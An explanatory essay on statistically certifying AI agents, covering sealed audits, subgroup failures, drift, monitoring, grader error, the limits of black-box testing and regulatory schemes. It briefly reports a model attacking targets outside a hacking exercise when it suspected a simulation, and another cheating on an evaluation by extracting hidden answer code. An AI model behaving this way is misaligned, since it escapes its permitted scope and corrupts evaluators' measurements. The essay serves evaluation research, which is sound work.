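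Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that its actions have no consequences. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. AISI notes that if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence about its behaviour in the real world. The drop from 12% to 0.4% also shows that a failure rate measured under one set of instructions may be a poor predictor of the rate under another.

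### Sealed audits

deVadoss's remedy is to draw the audit from real traffic, so that there are no separate test cases to recognise. Before the first request arrives, the auditor secretly chooses at random which 400 of the next 40,000 requests, say, will count. The auditor then publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that hides the list but makes it impossible to change later without detection. The agent handles all 40,000 requests as usual. Afterwards, graders judge the 400 chosen cases, and the auditor reveals the list so that others can check it against the commitment.

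The agent cannot know which requests count towards the test, so it fails those at the same rate as the rest. An agent with a 6% failure rate passes 0.2% of the time, no matter how good it is at recognising ordinary tests.

The method works only if graders can establish afterwards whether each decision was right and the agent cannot detect their work while deciding. The graders must also be independent, because a company that controls them can corrupt the result. deVadoss has not yet tried the method on a real system, and proposes a trial with a software agent whose results a program can check.

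The method also exposes real customers to the agent's failures, which ordinary testing avoids. An agent with a 6% failure rate would decide about 2,400 of the 40,000 requests wrongly before the auditor reached a verdict. A company can correct wrong refunds later, but a sealed audit would be a poor way to test whether an agent causes irreversible harm.

### Groups that the average hides

Even if the traffic data are accurate and the system does not recognize that it is being tested, an audit can still approve a system that works badly for a small group. In another of deVadoss's simulations, the agent fails on 15% of requests from one group and 2% of all others. If the group makes 1% of requests, the overall failure rate is 2.13%, and a 400-run audit includes only about four requests from that group.

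| Group's share of use | Chance of passing with 400 runs | Chance of passing with 1,600 runs | Runs needed to certify the group too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.9% | 100.0% | 31,200 |
| 2% | 80.1% | 100.0% | 15,600 |
| 5% | 62.8% | 99.8% | 6,240 |
| 10% | 33.0% | 91.0% | 3,120 |
| 20% | 4.2% | 9.0% | 1,560 |

These passes are correct because the agent meets the overall requirement in every row, even though the group's failure rate is three times the limit. An agent that failed every request from a group that makes up 1% of use would still pass the 400-run audit about 47% of the time.

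The last column gives the audit size needed for an 80% chance of certifying the group if the agent works well for it. This takes 312 of the group's requests, so if the group makes 1% of all requests, the auditor has to draw about 31,200. An auditor who can identify the group's requests beforehand can select those 312 directly without running the rest. An audit this large is therefore needed mainly when it is hard to tell which requests come from the group, or when the group's requests are hard to find. The auditor also has to know which group to protect, unlike the adaptive auditors described earlier, who search for groups the agent serves poorly.

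*Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) shows that this kind of failure can happen without anyone intending it. The paper is about software that checks whether a required response follows an event in time, such as a documented intervention after a hospital alarm. An AI model proposes changes to the rule, and a fixed program tests each proposal on new cases before adopting it.

In a simulation with 30,000 alarms, the model proposed a longer time limit. Staff met it for 95.3% of all alarms but only 60.8% of the critical ones, which made up about a tenth. The change passed a test of the overall rate after 3,321 alarms but never passed a test that also checked the critical alarms separately. The model had learned to predict the overall success rate and was never given the rate for critical alarms.

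Lanotte calculates that showing a success rate of at least 90% on critical alarms requires 928 critical alarms without a failure. If 1% of alarms are critical, the program has to observe 92,800 alarms on average. These numbers are high in large part because the calculation uses a cautious bound that allows for repeated checks and for outcomes that depend on earlier ones. In a separate simulation with independent outcomes, the bound required a median of 1,461 cases, while an exact test that also allowed for repeated checks required 240.

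### Change after the audit

Suppose the refund agent fails five of 400 test runs. If requests stay as they were, it will keep failing about 1% of the time. If fraudsters discover a new trick the next morning, its failure rate might rise to 20%. The audit record is the same in both cases, so the auditor cannot calculate from it which one will happen.

Lanotte makes the general point that two random processes can produce identical records up to the moment of certification and have different success rates afterwards. The test results therefore support a claim only about the audited cases. Extending that claim to later use requires a persistence assumption, which connects conditions during the audit to those that follow.

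An agent's current failure rate may differ from its average over the audit. If an agent fails 1% of the time in the first 300 runs and 9% in the last 100, its average is 3%. A certificate that the average is below 5% would be correct, even though the agent now fails at almost twice that rate.

A guarantee can allow for some change between testing and use. deVadoss shows that when only the mix of requests changes, the failure rate can rise by at most the share of traffic that has moved between types, multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest failure rates. If an agent fails on 1% of routine requests and 20% of disputes, an increase in disputes from 10% to 15% of traffic raises the overall failure rate by 0.95 percentage points, from 2.9% to 3.85%. An auditor could therefore certify the agent on the condition that disputes stay below 15%, which the company can check. The bound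 does not apply if disputes themselves become harder to judge.

### Withdrawing a certificate

A company can also keep checking results after release and withdraw the agent if its failure rate rises. The monitor bets in the opposite direction from the auditor. Its null hypothesis is that the agent still meets the 5% limit, and it might bet on a failure rate of 10%. Each failure then doubles the monitor's wealth, and each success multiplies it by 0.90/0.95. If the agent always meets the limit, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 and triggering a false alarm.

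If a monitor puts all its initial wealth into a single test that starts on the first day, a long good record makes it slow to detect a later rise in failures. After 1,000 requests at a 2% failure rate, its wealth, which measures the evidence that the failure rate is too high, would be about 10^-17. Once failures rose, it would take hundreds of requests to recover that loss. The monitor can avoid this by dividing its initial wealth among tests that start at different times, as some of the adaptive auditors do.

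deVadoss simulated 2,000 streams of 2,000 requests, in which the agent's failure rate rose from 2% halfway through. The monitor, which combined several bets, handed the remaining requests to a fallback with a 1% failure rate when it raised an alarm. If the rate rose to 20%, the monitor raised an alarm in every stream, after 55 requests on average, and reduced the total number of failures from 220 to 41. If it rose to 8%, the monitor raised an alarm in only 45% of streams, after an average of 490 requests, and failures fell from 100 to 84. Monitoring thus protects well against a sudden collapse, but an agent that has become only moderately unfit can operate for a long time before anyone notices.

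Withdrawing an agent can cost more than it saves. If a wrong refund costs $100 and staff decide 1% of requests wrongly, replacing an agent that fails 8% of the time saves $7 per request in errors, and replacing one that fails 20% of the time saves $19. If staff cost more per request than the errors they prevent, the company loses money by withdrawing the agent. deVadoss warns that a regulator who counts only incidents will favour withdrawal regardless of its cost.

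In the simulations, the monitor immediately receives feedback on whether each decision was right. In practice, customers who wrongly receive a refund rarely complain, so the company has to check a random sample of decisions itself. The certificate's expiry date limits how long anyone has to rely on persistence when the monitor detects nothing. A company that wants to continue after an alarm or expiry needs a new audit, which uses part of its error budget.

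### Deciding what counts as a failure

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. The evaluation found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

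| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates come from the same runs but differ by a factor of more than 20. The interval for the standard rule contains neither of the other two estimates, because it describes only the uncertainty from a limited set of tasks under that rule. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Leaving the cheating out removed all the data for several long tasks, which is partly why the interval became so wide.

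The same choice can decide whether a system gets a certificate. Suppose the refund agent makes 8 wrong decisions in 400 runs, and in 6 others closes the request without deciding anything. If the auditor counts those 6 as successes, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3.9% and the agent passes. If the auditor counts them as failures, the bound is about 5.8% and the agent does not pass. An auditor who chooses the rule after seeing these numbers can therefore decide whether the agent passes. If the auditor did not foresee such cases, the cautious option is to count them all as failures.

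### Errors by the grader

Even with a clear definition, a grader can misjudge individual runs. If a grader catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good results, the reported failure rate is

r = s · p + f · (1 − p).

If a grader misses half of all failures and never marks a good result as a failure, an agent that fails 6% of the time appears to fail 3% of the time, and its chance of passing the 400-run audit rises from 0.2% to 46%. If a grader catches every failure but also marks 3% of good results as failures, an agent that fails 2% of the time appears to fail 4.9% of the time, and its chance of passing falls from 89% to about 2%.

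Solving the equation for p gives

p = (r − f)/(s − f),

a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. This is only an estimate, while a certificate needs an upper bound that also allows for uncertainty about the grader. The auditor can safely ignore false alarms, since they only make the agent look worse. This leaves p ≤ r/s.

Suppose people give the grader 200 decisions that they know to be wrong, and it catches 180. At an error level of 2.5%, the lower bound on s, the share of failures the grader catches, is 85%. To certify a failure rate below 5%, the auditor must then show that the reported rate is below 85% of 5%, or 4.25%. Testing this at a further 2.5% error level permits 9 reported failures in 400 runs, instead of the 11 that a 5% limit would permit. The two error levels add up to 5%. An agent with a 2% failure rate passes about 81%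 of the time if the grader really catches 90% of failures and raises no false alarms.

The correction fails if the 200 known mistakes are easier to spot than the agent's own. A grader might catch the crude errors of an old version and miss the subtler ones of its successor. People can avoid this problem by rechecking a random sample of the runs that the grader passed. Suppose the grader flags 80 of 4,000 runs, and people recheck 146 of the others and find no mistakes. At an error level of 2.5% each, the upper bounds on the share of runs flagged and on the share of passed runs with mistakes are both just under 2.5%, so the upper bound on the failure rate is below 5%. But a fixed plan in which people grade every run needs only 234 runs to give an agent with a 2% failure rate an 80% chance of passing. In this example, the automatic grader saves 88 human judgments but requires 3,766 more runs.

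## Whether a certificate must state a probability

The certificates described so far contain at least two numbers, a threshold and an error level. A customer or a regulator may want something shorter, such as "safe" or "approved". What tests can establish determines whether an auditor can honestly offer that. People who agree about the statistics can still disagree about how much of the evidence the published verdict should repeat.

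### Refuting and confirming a rule

Suppose the company claims that the refund agent never shows one customer another customer's data. A single leak would refute this claim, but even a million conversations without a leak would not prove it, because the next conversation may contain one. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none.

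*A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (Torabi Dashti and Basin, 2020) makes this precise by distinguishing prohibitions, which a system cannot break by doing less, from obligations, which it cannot break by doing more. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs learns that the system does certain things, but never that it does nothing else. Tests can therefore refute a prohibition, such as "never leak data", but not confirm it. The reverse holds for an obligation, such as "be able to issue a refund", which tests can confirm but not refute.

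The proof holds for any number of possible inputs. Even a system that accepts only one input might answer it differently the next time. A tester can rule this out only by knowing, from a source other than the tests, that the same input always produces the same output. This matters for language models, which often choose their words partly at random, and for agents whose memory changes between sessions.

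Random sampling avoids the problem by weakening the claim. The auditor tries to show that the agent leaks data in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations from the operating distribution, rather than never. At an error level of 5%, about 3,000 sampled conversations without a leak are enough. The sample is evidence about untested conversations because each of them had the same chance of being drawn. The auditor has to accept that the leak rate may be above zero and that the conclusion may be wrong.

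### Average performance in several settings

A company may want one certificate to cover many shops with different customers. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) work out how many tests it takes to estimate a model's average performance in each of m environments. The chance that any estimate is off by more than ε must be at most δ.

If the environments have nothing in common, the auditor has to test each one separately. If they overlap, one sample can serve them all. The auditor draws cases from a single shared mix and reweights the outcomes for each environment, as in the tests that favour hard cases. To stop a few heavily weighted cases from dominating, the auditor splits the sample into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. The number of tests this requires grows in proportion to

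(1 + V) · ln(m/δ) / ε².

V measures how far the environments differ from the shared mix. For an environment with case probabilities p and a shared mix with probabilities q, the difference is the χ² divergence,

Σ (p − q)² / q,

summed over all types of case. V is the divergence of the worst-covered environment when the auditor chooses the best possible shared mix.

Suppose disputes make up 5% of requests at one shop and 20% at another, and the shops are otherwise alike. The best shared mix has 12.5% disputes, which makes V equal to 0.075²/(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.05. Covering both shops therefore takes only slightly more tests than covering one, and the same mix suits any similar shop with a share of disputes between 5% and 20%. But if fifty shops each serve customers in a different language, V is 49 and a shared sample saves nothing.

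Even an infinite number of environments can be manageable. Suppose each case has k yes-or-no features, each present independently with the same probability, and the environments differ only in that probability. The number of tests then grows roughly as √k, apart from a logarithmic factor.

These results hold for any model, regardless of its internal workings. They require the auditor to know the mix of cases in each environment, which Wu and colleagues assume. The formula shows how the required sample size grows but omits the constant factor, so an auditor cannot use it to calculate a sample size.

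### Rules that must hold for every input

Sampling works much less well if the claim is that a model makes no mistakes at all, or at most a fixed number. Wu and colleagues prove this for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Each circuit takes n bits as input, and its output is 1 if the model fails on that input and 0 if it does not. The evaluator tries to estimate the number of failing inputs to within M, using T tests. If

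T · (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ / 4,

no method can do this with a success probability of at least two-thirds for every small circuit, even if each test depends on the earlier results.

The proof compares a model that never fails with one that fails on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs at a random position. By the inequality above, T tests have at most a 25% chance of hitting the block. If they miss it, the evaluator sees no failures from either model and has to give the same answer for both. An answer of M or less is too low by more than M for the faulty model, and a higher answer is too high by more than M for the other. If each model is equally likely, the evaluator is off by more than M at least 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5%, of the time. The faulty model is also very simple, because it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers.

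If a model takes 64-bit inputs and fails on a block of about two million of them, 2.3 trillion tests have at least a 75% chance of missing the whole block. An evaluator running a billion tests a second for 146 years still could not reliably tell a perfect model from one with a single failing input.

This is consistent with the zero-failure rule, because the hidden block covers at most 1/(4T) of all inputs, while T clean runs on random inputs support an upper bound of about 3/T on the failure rate. A certificate that the failure rate is below 3/T would be correct for both models, but the claim that the model *never* fails would be false for one of them, and no feasible number of tests would show which.

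The difference matters most when somebody chooses the inputs. Suppose the refund agent approves any claim that mentions one particular invoice number. Ordinary customers will rarely mention it, so the failure rate stays tiny, but a fraudster who learns the number can use it every day.

The theorem concerns the hardest circuits, but some kinds of model are easy to check. A parity function, for instance, outputs whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if an evaluator knows that a model computes *some* parity function, a model that computes the wrong one has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 random tests. Certifying a rule thus requires knowing how a model's outputs on the tested inputs relate to its outputs on the rest. Wu and colleagues expect their negative result to extend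 to neural networks, including the transformers behind language models, but have not proved it.

*Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about training. A learning algorithm is stable if small changes to the training data rarely change its predictions much. The paper proves that with limited data, a tester who can only run the algorithm cannot do much better than guess whether it is stable.

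### Systems that produce the same data

Some claims are impossible to certify even at a modest confidence level. Suppose one version of the refund agent always follows the refund policy, and another follows it until 1 January and then approves every request. Tests in December produce the same results for both, so a procedure that relies on those tests to certify the first agent for use in January will certify the second just as often. If the procedure's error level is 5%, it can certify the second agent, and therefore the first, at most 5% of the time, however many tests it runs.

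He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, turn this argument into a general theorem. They study claims about how a network computes its answers, such as which of its parts carry a piece of information. Auditors make this kind of claim when they say that no hidden mechanism lies behind a model's good behaviour. The theorem uses the information distance D, which measures how quickly the data favour the true system over the most similar system for which the claim is false. More exactly, it is the average gain per trial in the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, under the best choice of experiments. If D is zero, no sample is large enough. If D is positive, a procedure that is sure to certify the claim eventually needs on average at least

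ln(1/α) / D

trials.

The formula also applies to ordinary failure rates. With a threshold of 5% and α = 0.05, an agent that fails 2% of the time needs at least 247 runs, close to the roughly 250 that a bet on 2% needs. An agent that fails 4% of the time needs at least 2,660 runs, and one that fails 4.5% of the time needs about 11,000. Near the threshold, halving the distance between the failure rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

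When D is zero, an audit needs a different kind of access. He and colleagues built two small networks that respond identically to every input after a set delay, although one has feedback loops and the other passes signals in only one direction. No number of input-output tests can tell them apart, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

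Partial access may still leave the answer open, because an unrecorded unit can change the measured property without changing the data. With fuller access, He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims about the internal circuits of language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. For 89% of those, the number of trials fell within the range predicted beforehand. The claims were about which components carry certain information, so they are far narrower than a claim that a model is safe.

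### Proof and exhaustive testing

Formal proof is the best argument for a certificate that states no probability. A proof starts from the system's internal description, so the limits on black-box tests do not apply to it.

The standard example is a set of 45 small neural networks developed for ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and recommends whether to turn. Each network has 300 neurons, which output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass the input on. For any fixed pattern of zeros, the network is a set of linear equations, and a standard algorithm can determine whether any input breaks a given rule. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, far too many to try them all. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a method that checks both cases for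 a neuron only when necessary.

Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a stated range of positions and speeds. It also found inputs for which one network broke another desired rule. Such a proof covers every input in the range, including any that an attacker might pick, and needs no operating distribution or error level.

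However, Katz and colleagues also showed that the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Later tools can handle much larger image classifiers, but they usually prove only that small changes to one particular image will not alter its label. The proofs also may not hold when the program runs. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to construct inputs that were misclassified by networks verified as robust.

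Proving that a language model follows a rule is hard because the model is large and because the rule itself can be hard to state precisely. The rule for ACAS Xu is easy to write as a formula because distance and speed are numbers. Nobody has a formula for whether a customer's complaint justifies a refund, so there is no precise statement to prove.

Exhaustive testing can also establish that a rule holds if the set of inputs is small enough. Suppose a separate program blocks any refund above $500 unless an employee approves it. If the program looks only at the amount and the approval, and refunds never exceed $10,000, there are about two million combinations, counting in cents, and a computer can test them all in seconds. The result is certain if the program always treats the same combination in the same way and the agent has no other way to pay out money.

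A company can therefore state without qualification that its agent cannot pay more than $500 without approval, and state with an error level that the same agent wrongly decides fewer than 5% of requests.

### The case for a plain verdict

The published result can be a simple pass even when the evidence is statistical. The US telecommunications agency NTIA, in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), cites a definition of certification as an independent body's statement that a system has met criteria set beforehand. This definition does not require the verdict to include a number. NTIA also suggests that a rigorous voluntary scheme could help buyers navigate the market and encourage companies to compete on trustworthiness. Buyers can easily recognise and compare passes, but few know how to interpret a failure rate below 4.87% at an error level of 2.5%.

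A plain verdict is also easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a company has a valid certificate without reconsidering how many wrong refunds are acceptable. The company, too, has to make a yes-or-no decision about whether to release the agent.

Some requirements cannot be expressed as a rate. In *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) describe the certification scheme of the Austrian testing company TÜV Austria, which distinguishes quantitative requirements from qualitative ones. How often a system gives the right answer is quantitative, but they think an auditor has to judge some other properties qualitatively, such as whether a person can take control in time.

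A plain verdict omits the margin by which an agent passed. An agent with no failures in 400 runs and one with 11 both pass the audit with a 5% threshold, but the upper bounds on their failure rates are 0.92% and 4.87%. A shop that needs a rate below 2% can therefore use the first agent but not the second. If the certificate states only "pass", the shop has to pay for a new audit to learn whether an agent meets its requirement.

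Publishing the bound can also mislead buyers when they compare products. An agent that fails 8 times in 400 runs has an upper bound of about 3.9%, and one that fails 80 times in 4,000 runs has an upper bound of about 2.5%. Both failed 2% of their tests. A buyer who ranks them by upper bound would prefer the second agent only because its developer paid for more runs, so the certificate should also give the number of runs and failures.

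### Verdicts near the threshold

Factories often approve a supplier if a quality measure estimated from a sample of parts reaches a fixed value. One such measure is C_pk, which compares a product's variation with the permitted limits and is commonly required to be at least 1.33. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, show that a supplier whose true C_pk is exactly 1.33 has a chance of approval that approaches 50% as the sample grows, because the estimate becomes about equally likely to fall above or below 1.33.

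For a true value C near the requirement C₀, the chance of approval after n measurements is approximately

Φ(√n · (C − C₀) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is about 1.05 when C is 1.33. With 30 measurements, a supplier at 1.43 would still fail about 30% of the time. The range of true values for which the outcome is uncertain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Four times as many measurements halve it.

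If a certificate has a controlled error level, an agent exactly at the threshold no longer has an even chance of passing. In the 400-run audit, an agent that fails exactly 5% of the time passes only 1.9% of the time. Agents with a true failure rate of about 2.9% now pass half of their audits, although they are well within the limit. With 4,000 runs, the failure rate at which agents pass half the time rises to about 4.3%. Controlling false certification thus shifts the uncertainty from unfit systems to fit ones, where it costs the developer money but does not expose customers to an unfit agent.

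Readers cannot see this uncertainty in a plain verdict. If two auditors independently run an agent with a 3% failure rate 400 times each, they reach opposite verdicts about half the time. A customer might conclude that one of them was careless, although both followed the same correct procedure.

Schweighofer and colleagues give an example in which only the sample size differs. A classifier must be shown to be more than 90% accurate, at an error level of 5%, and it gets 94% of its test cases right. With 100 cases the p-value is 0.117 and the classifier fails, but with 200 cases the p-value is 0.032 and it passes. The classifier fails the first test mainly because 100 cases are too few. If its true accuracy is 94%, it has only a 28% chance of passing with 100 cases, compared with 58% with 200.

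### A yes-or-no decision about a rate

deVadoss combines a plain verdict with a statistical claim. He defines conformance as "a distribution, not a property", meaning a failure rate for a declared mix of cases, at a declared confidence level, within a declared scope and until a declared expiry. Besides the configuration, the mix, the threshold, the error level and the fallback, the full claim names a separate error level for monitoring after release, the number of requests for which the certificate is valid, and the policies that the system may follow.

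The audit result is still binary, but anyone who needs the margin can look at the numbers behind it.

The expiry limits how much harm can occur while a certificate is valid. If the certificate lasts for 100,000 requests and the failure rate stays below 5%, the expected number of wrong decisions is below 5,000. The audit cannot show how long conditions will stay the same, so somebody has to choose the period by judgment.

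deVadoss also gives the expiry a legal purpose. In American law, a company that breaks a safety regulation can count as negligent for that reason alone, if the regulation exists to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If regulations required certificates of this kind, a company that kept an agent running after the expiry date, or after the monitor raised an alarm, would be breaking such a rule. A court would not have to decide whether the company had been careful enough. He compares this with aircraft, whose airworthiness certificates remain valid only as long as the owner maintains them properly, and with drugs that receive early approval on condition that later studies confirm their benefit.

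His definition has no separate verdict for an agent that the auditor can neither certify nor show to be unfit, but one is easy to add. In the 400-run audit, the auditor certifies an agent that fails at most 11 times. With the same 2.5% error level in the other direction, the auditor can declare an agent unfit if it fails at least 30 times, because an agent that meets the 5% limit would fail that often less than 2.5% of the time. Anything from 12 to 29 failures is inconclusive.

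| True failure rate | Certified | Inconclusive | Declared unfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| 3% | 46% | 54% | 0% |
| 5% (the threshold) | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| 8% | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| 10% | 0% | 4% | 96% |

The third verdict removes much of the apparent conflict between auditors. Two audits of an agent with a 3% failure rate will still often differ, but one will return "certified" and the other "inconclusive", which are compatible. The third verdict also helps the developer decide what to do next, since an agent declared unfit needs repair, while an inconclusive result may require only more runs. The developer can continue the test if the auditor used an e-process or a confidence sequence, but a second attempt after a fixed 400-run audit needs its own share of the error budget.

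He and his colleagues use a similar rule for one of their tests. They certify a claim if every mechanism still plausible given the data satisfies it, and otherwise make no claim.

An inconclusive result must not count as permission to release the agent. In the table, 96% of audits of an agent exactly at the threshold are inconclusive, so a regulator who allowed agents with inconclusive results on the market would stop almost none of those at the threshold.

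In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose replacing the single verdict with a list of permitted uses and places that regulators revise as they learn more. A delivery drone that must land wherever it loses its wireless connection might be allowed to fly over suburbs but not over a city centre, where buildings block the signal and the drone could land on a delivery robot. Testing begins in the laboratory, continues in the real world under close supervision, and ends with monitored use. Regulators can return to an earlier stage at any time. Bakirtzis and colleagues compare this with how the FDA first approves drugs for limited uses.

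A list of permissions is more informative than a single pass and as easy to enforce. But each new permission is another chance for a false certificate, so the list as a whole needs an error budget or a fixed testing order. The supervised stage is also deliberately weighted toward difficult situations, so its raw results do not measure the failure rate in normal operation.

### What existing schemes require

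TÜV Austria's scheme comes closest to the statistical procedures described here. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, an applicant must describe how cases arise in use, the technical conditions the inputs have to meet, and a sampling method that a third party could repeat. A risk analysis then sets minimum performance requirements. For each requirement, the null hypothesis is that performance is insufficient. The tests must reject all of these hypotheses at a predefined error level that covers the requirements together.

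The sampling method can change what a result means. In one example, a system looks for scratches on metal parts, 80% of which are blue and the rest red. On a random sample, it could reach 80% accuracy by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If half the sample is red, 80% accuracy means that it judged at least 60% of the red parts correctly. People may interpret a written description of the system's use differently, so the scheme relies on how an average informed user would understand it, a standard borrowed from consumer law.

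The scheme bases the error level on how much remaining risk the developers are willing to accept. This is a weakness because other people may suffer the consequences of a false certificate. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set the failure threshold, and the same reasoning applies to the error level. Outsiders also have little opportunity to check the details. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes that the audit catalogue is not public, so other auditors cannot use it directly.

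*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), written by TÜV Austria and its research partners, says the resulting certificate was then the only one on the market to cover the quality of the finished product as well as the development process. It also reports that documenting all this is very difficult even for advanced developers.

Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, the provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, in some cases with the help of an independent assessor, and then attach the CE mark. deVadoss criticises the Act for treating conformance as a fixed property. He points out that it does not specify the confidence at which a claim holds, how long the claim holds, or what share of approved systems may be unfit.

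He is right that the Act does not require a confidence level, but it is somewhat closer to his proposal than this suggests. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, and Article 15 requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Under Article 44, certificates from independent assessors expire after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. However, many providers may assess their own systems, which then receive no such certificate.

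Technical standards could supply the missing number. In September 2025, Schweighofer and colleagues reported that the European standards bodies were still working on the details and that no detailed assessment scheme existed yet. The Act also requires representative test data but doesn't define exactly what that means for machine learning. Schweighofer and colleagues propose defining it as data sampled independently and at random from the described use.

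American rules leave more to the developer. The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, is voluntary. It recommends that organisations report the uncertainty of their measurements but does not prescribe how much risk they may tolerate. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The developers choose the thresholds, and the law sets no error level.

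Developers of the most capable models mostly publish categories rather than probabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classifies dangerous capabilities as High or Critical, and Anthropic links levels of safeguards to capability thresholds. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biological capability on similar grounds. In effect, both companies reached an inconclusive result and chose the cautious option, which is also the right default for a certificate. But neither company stated the probability that its procedure would clear a model that did need the safeguards.
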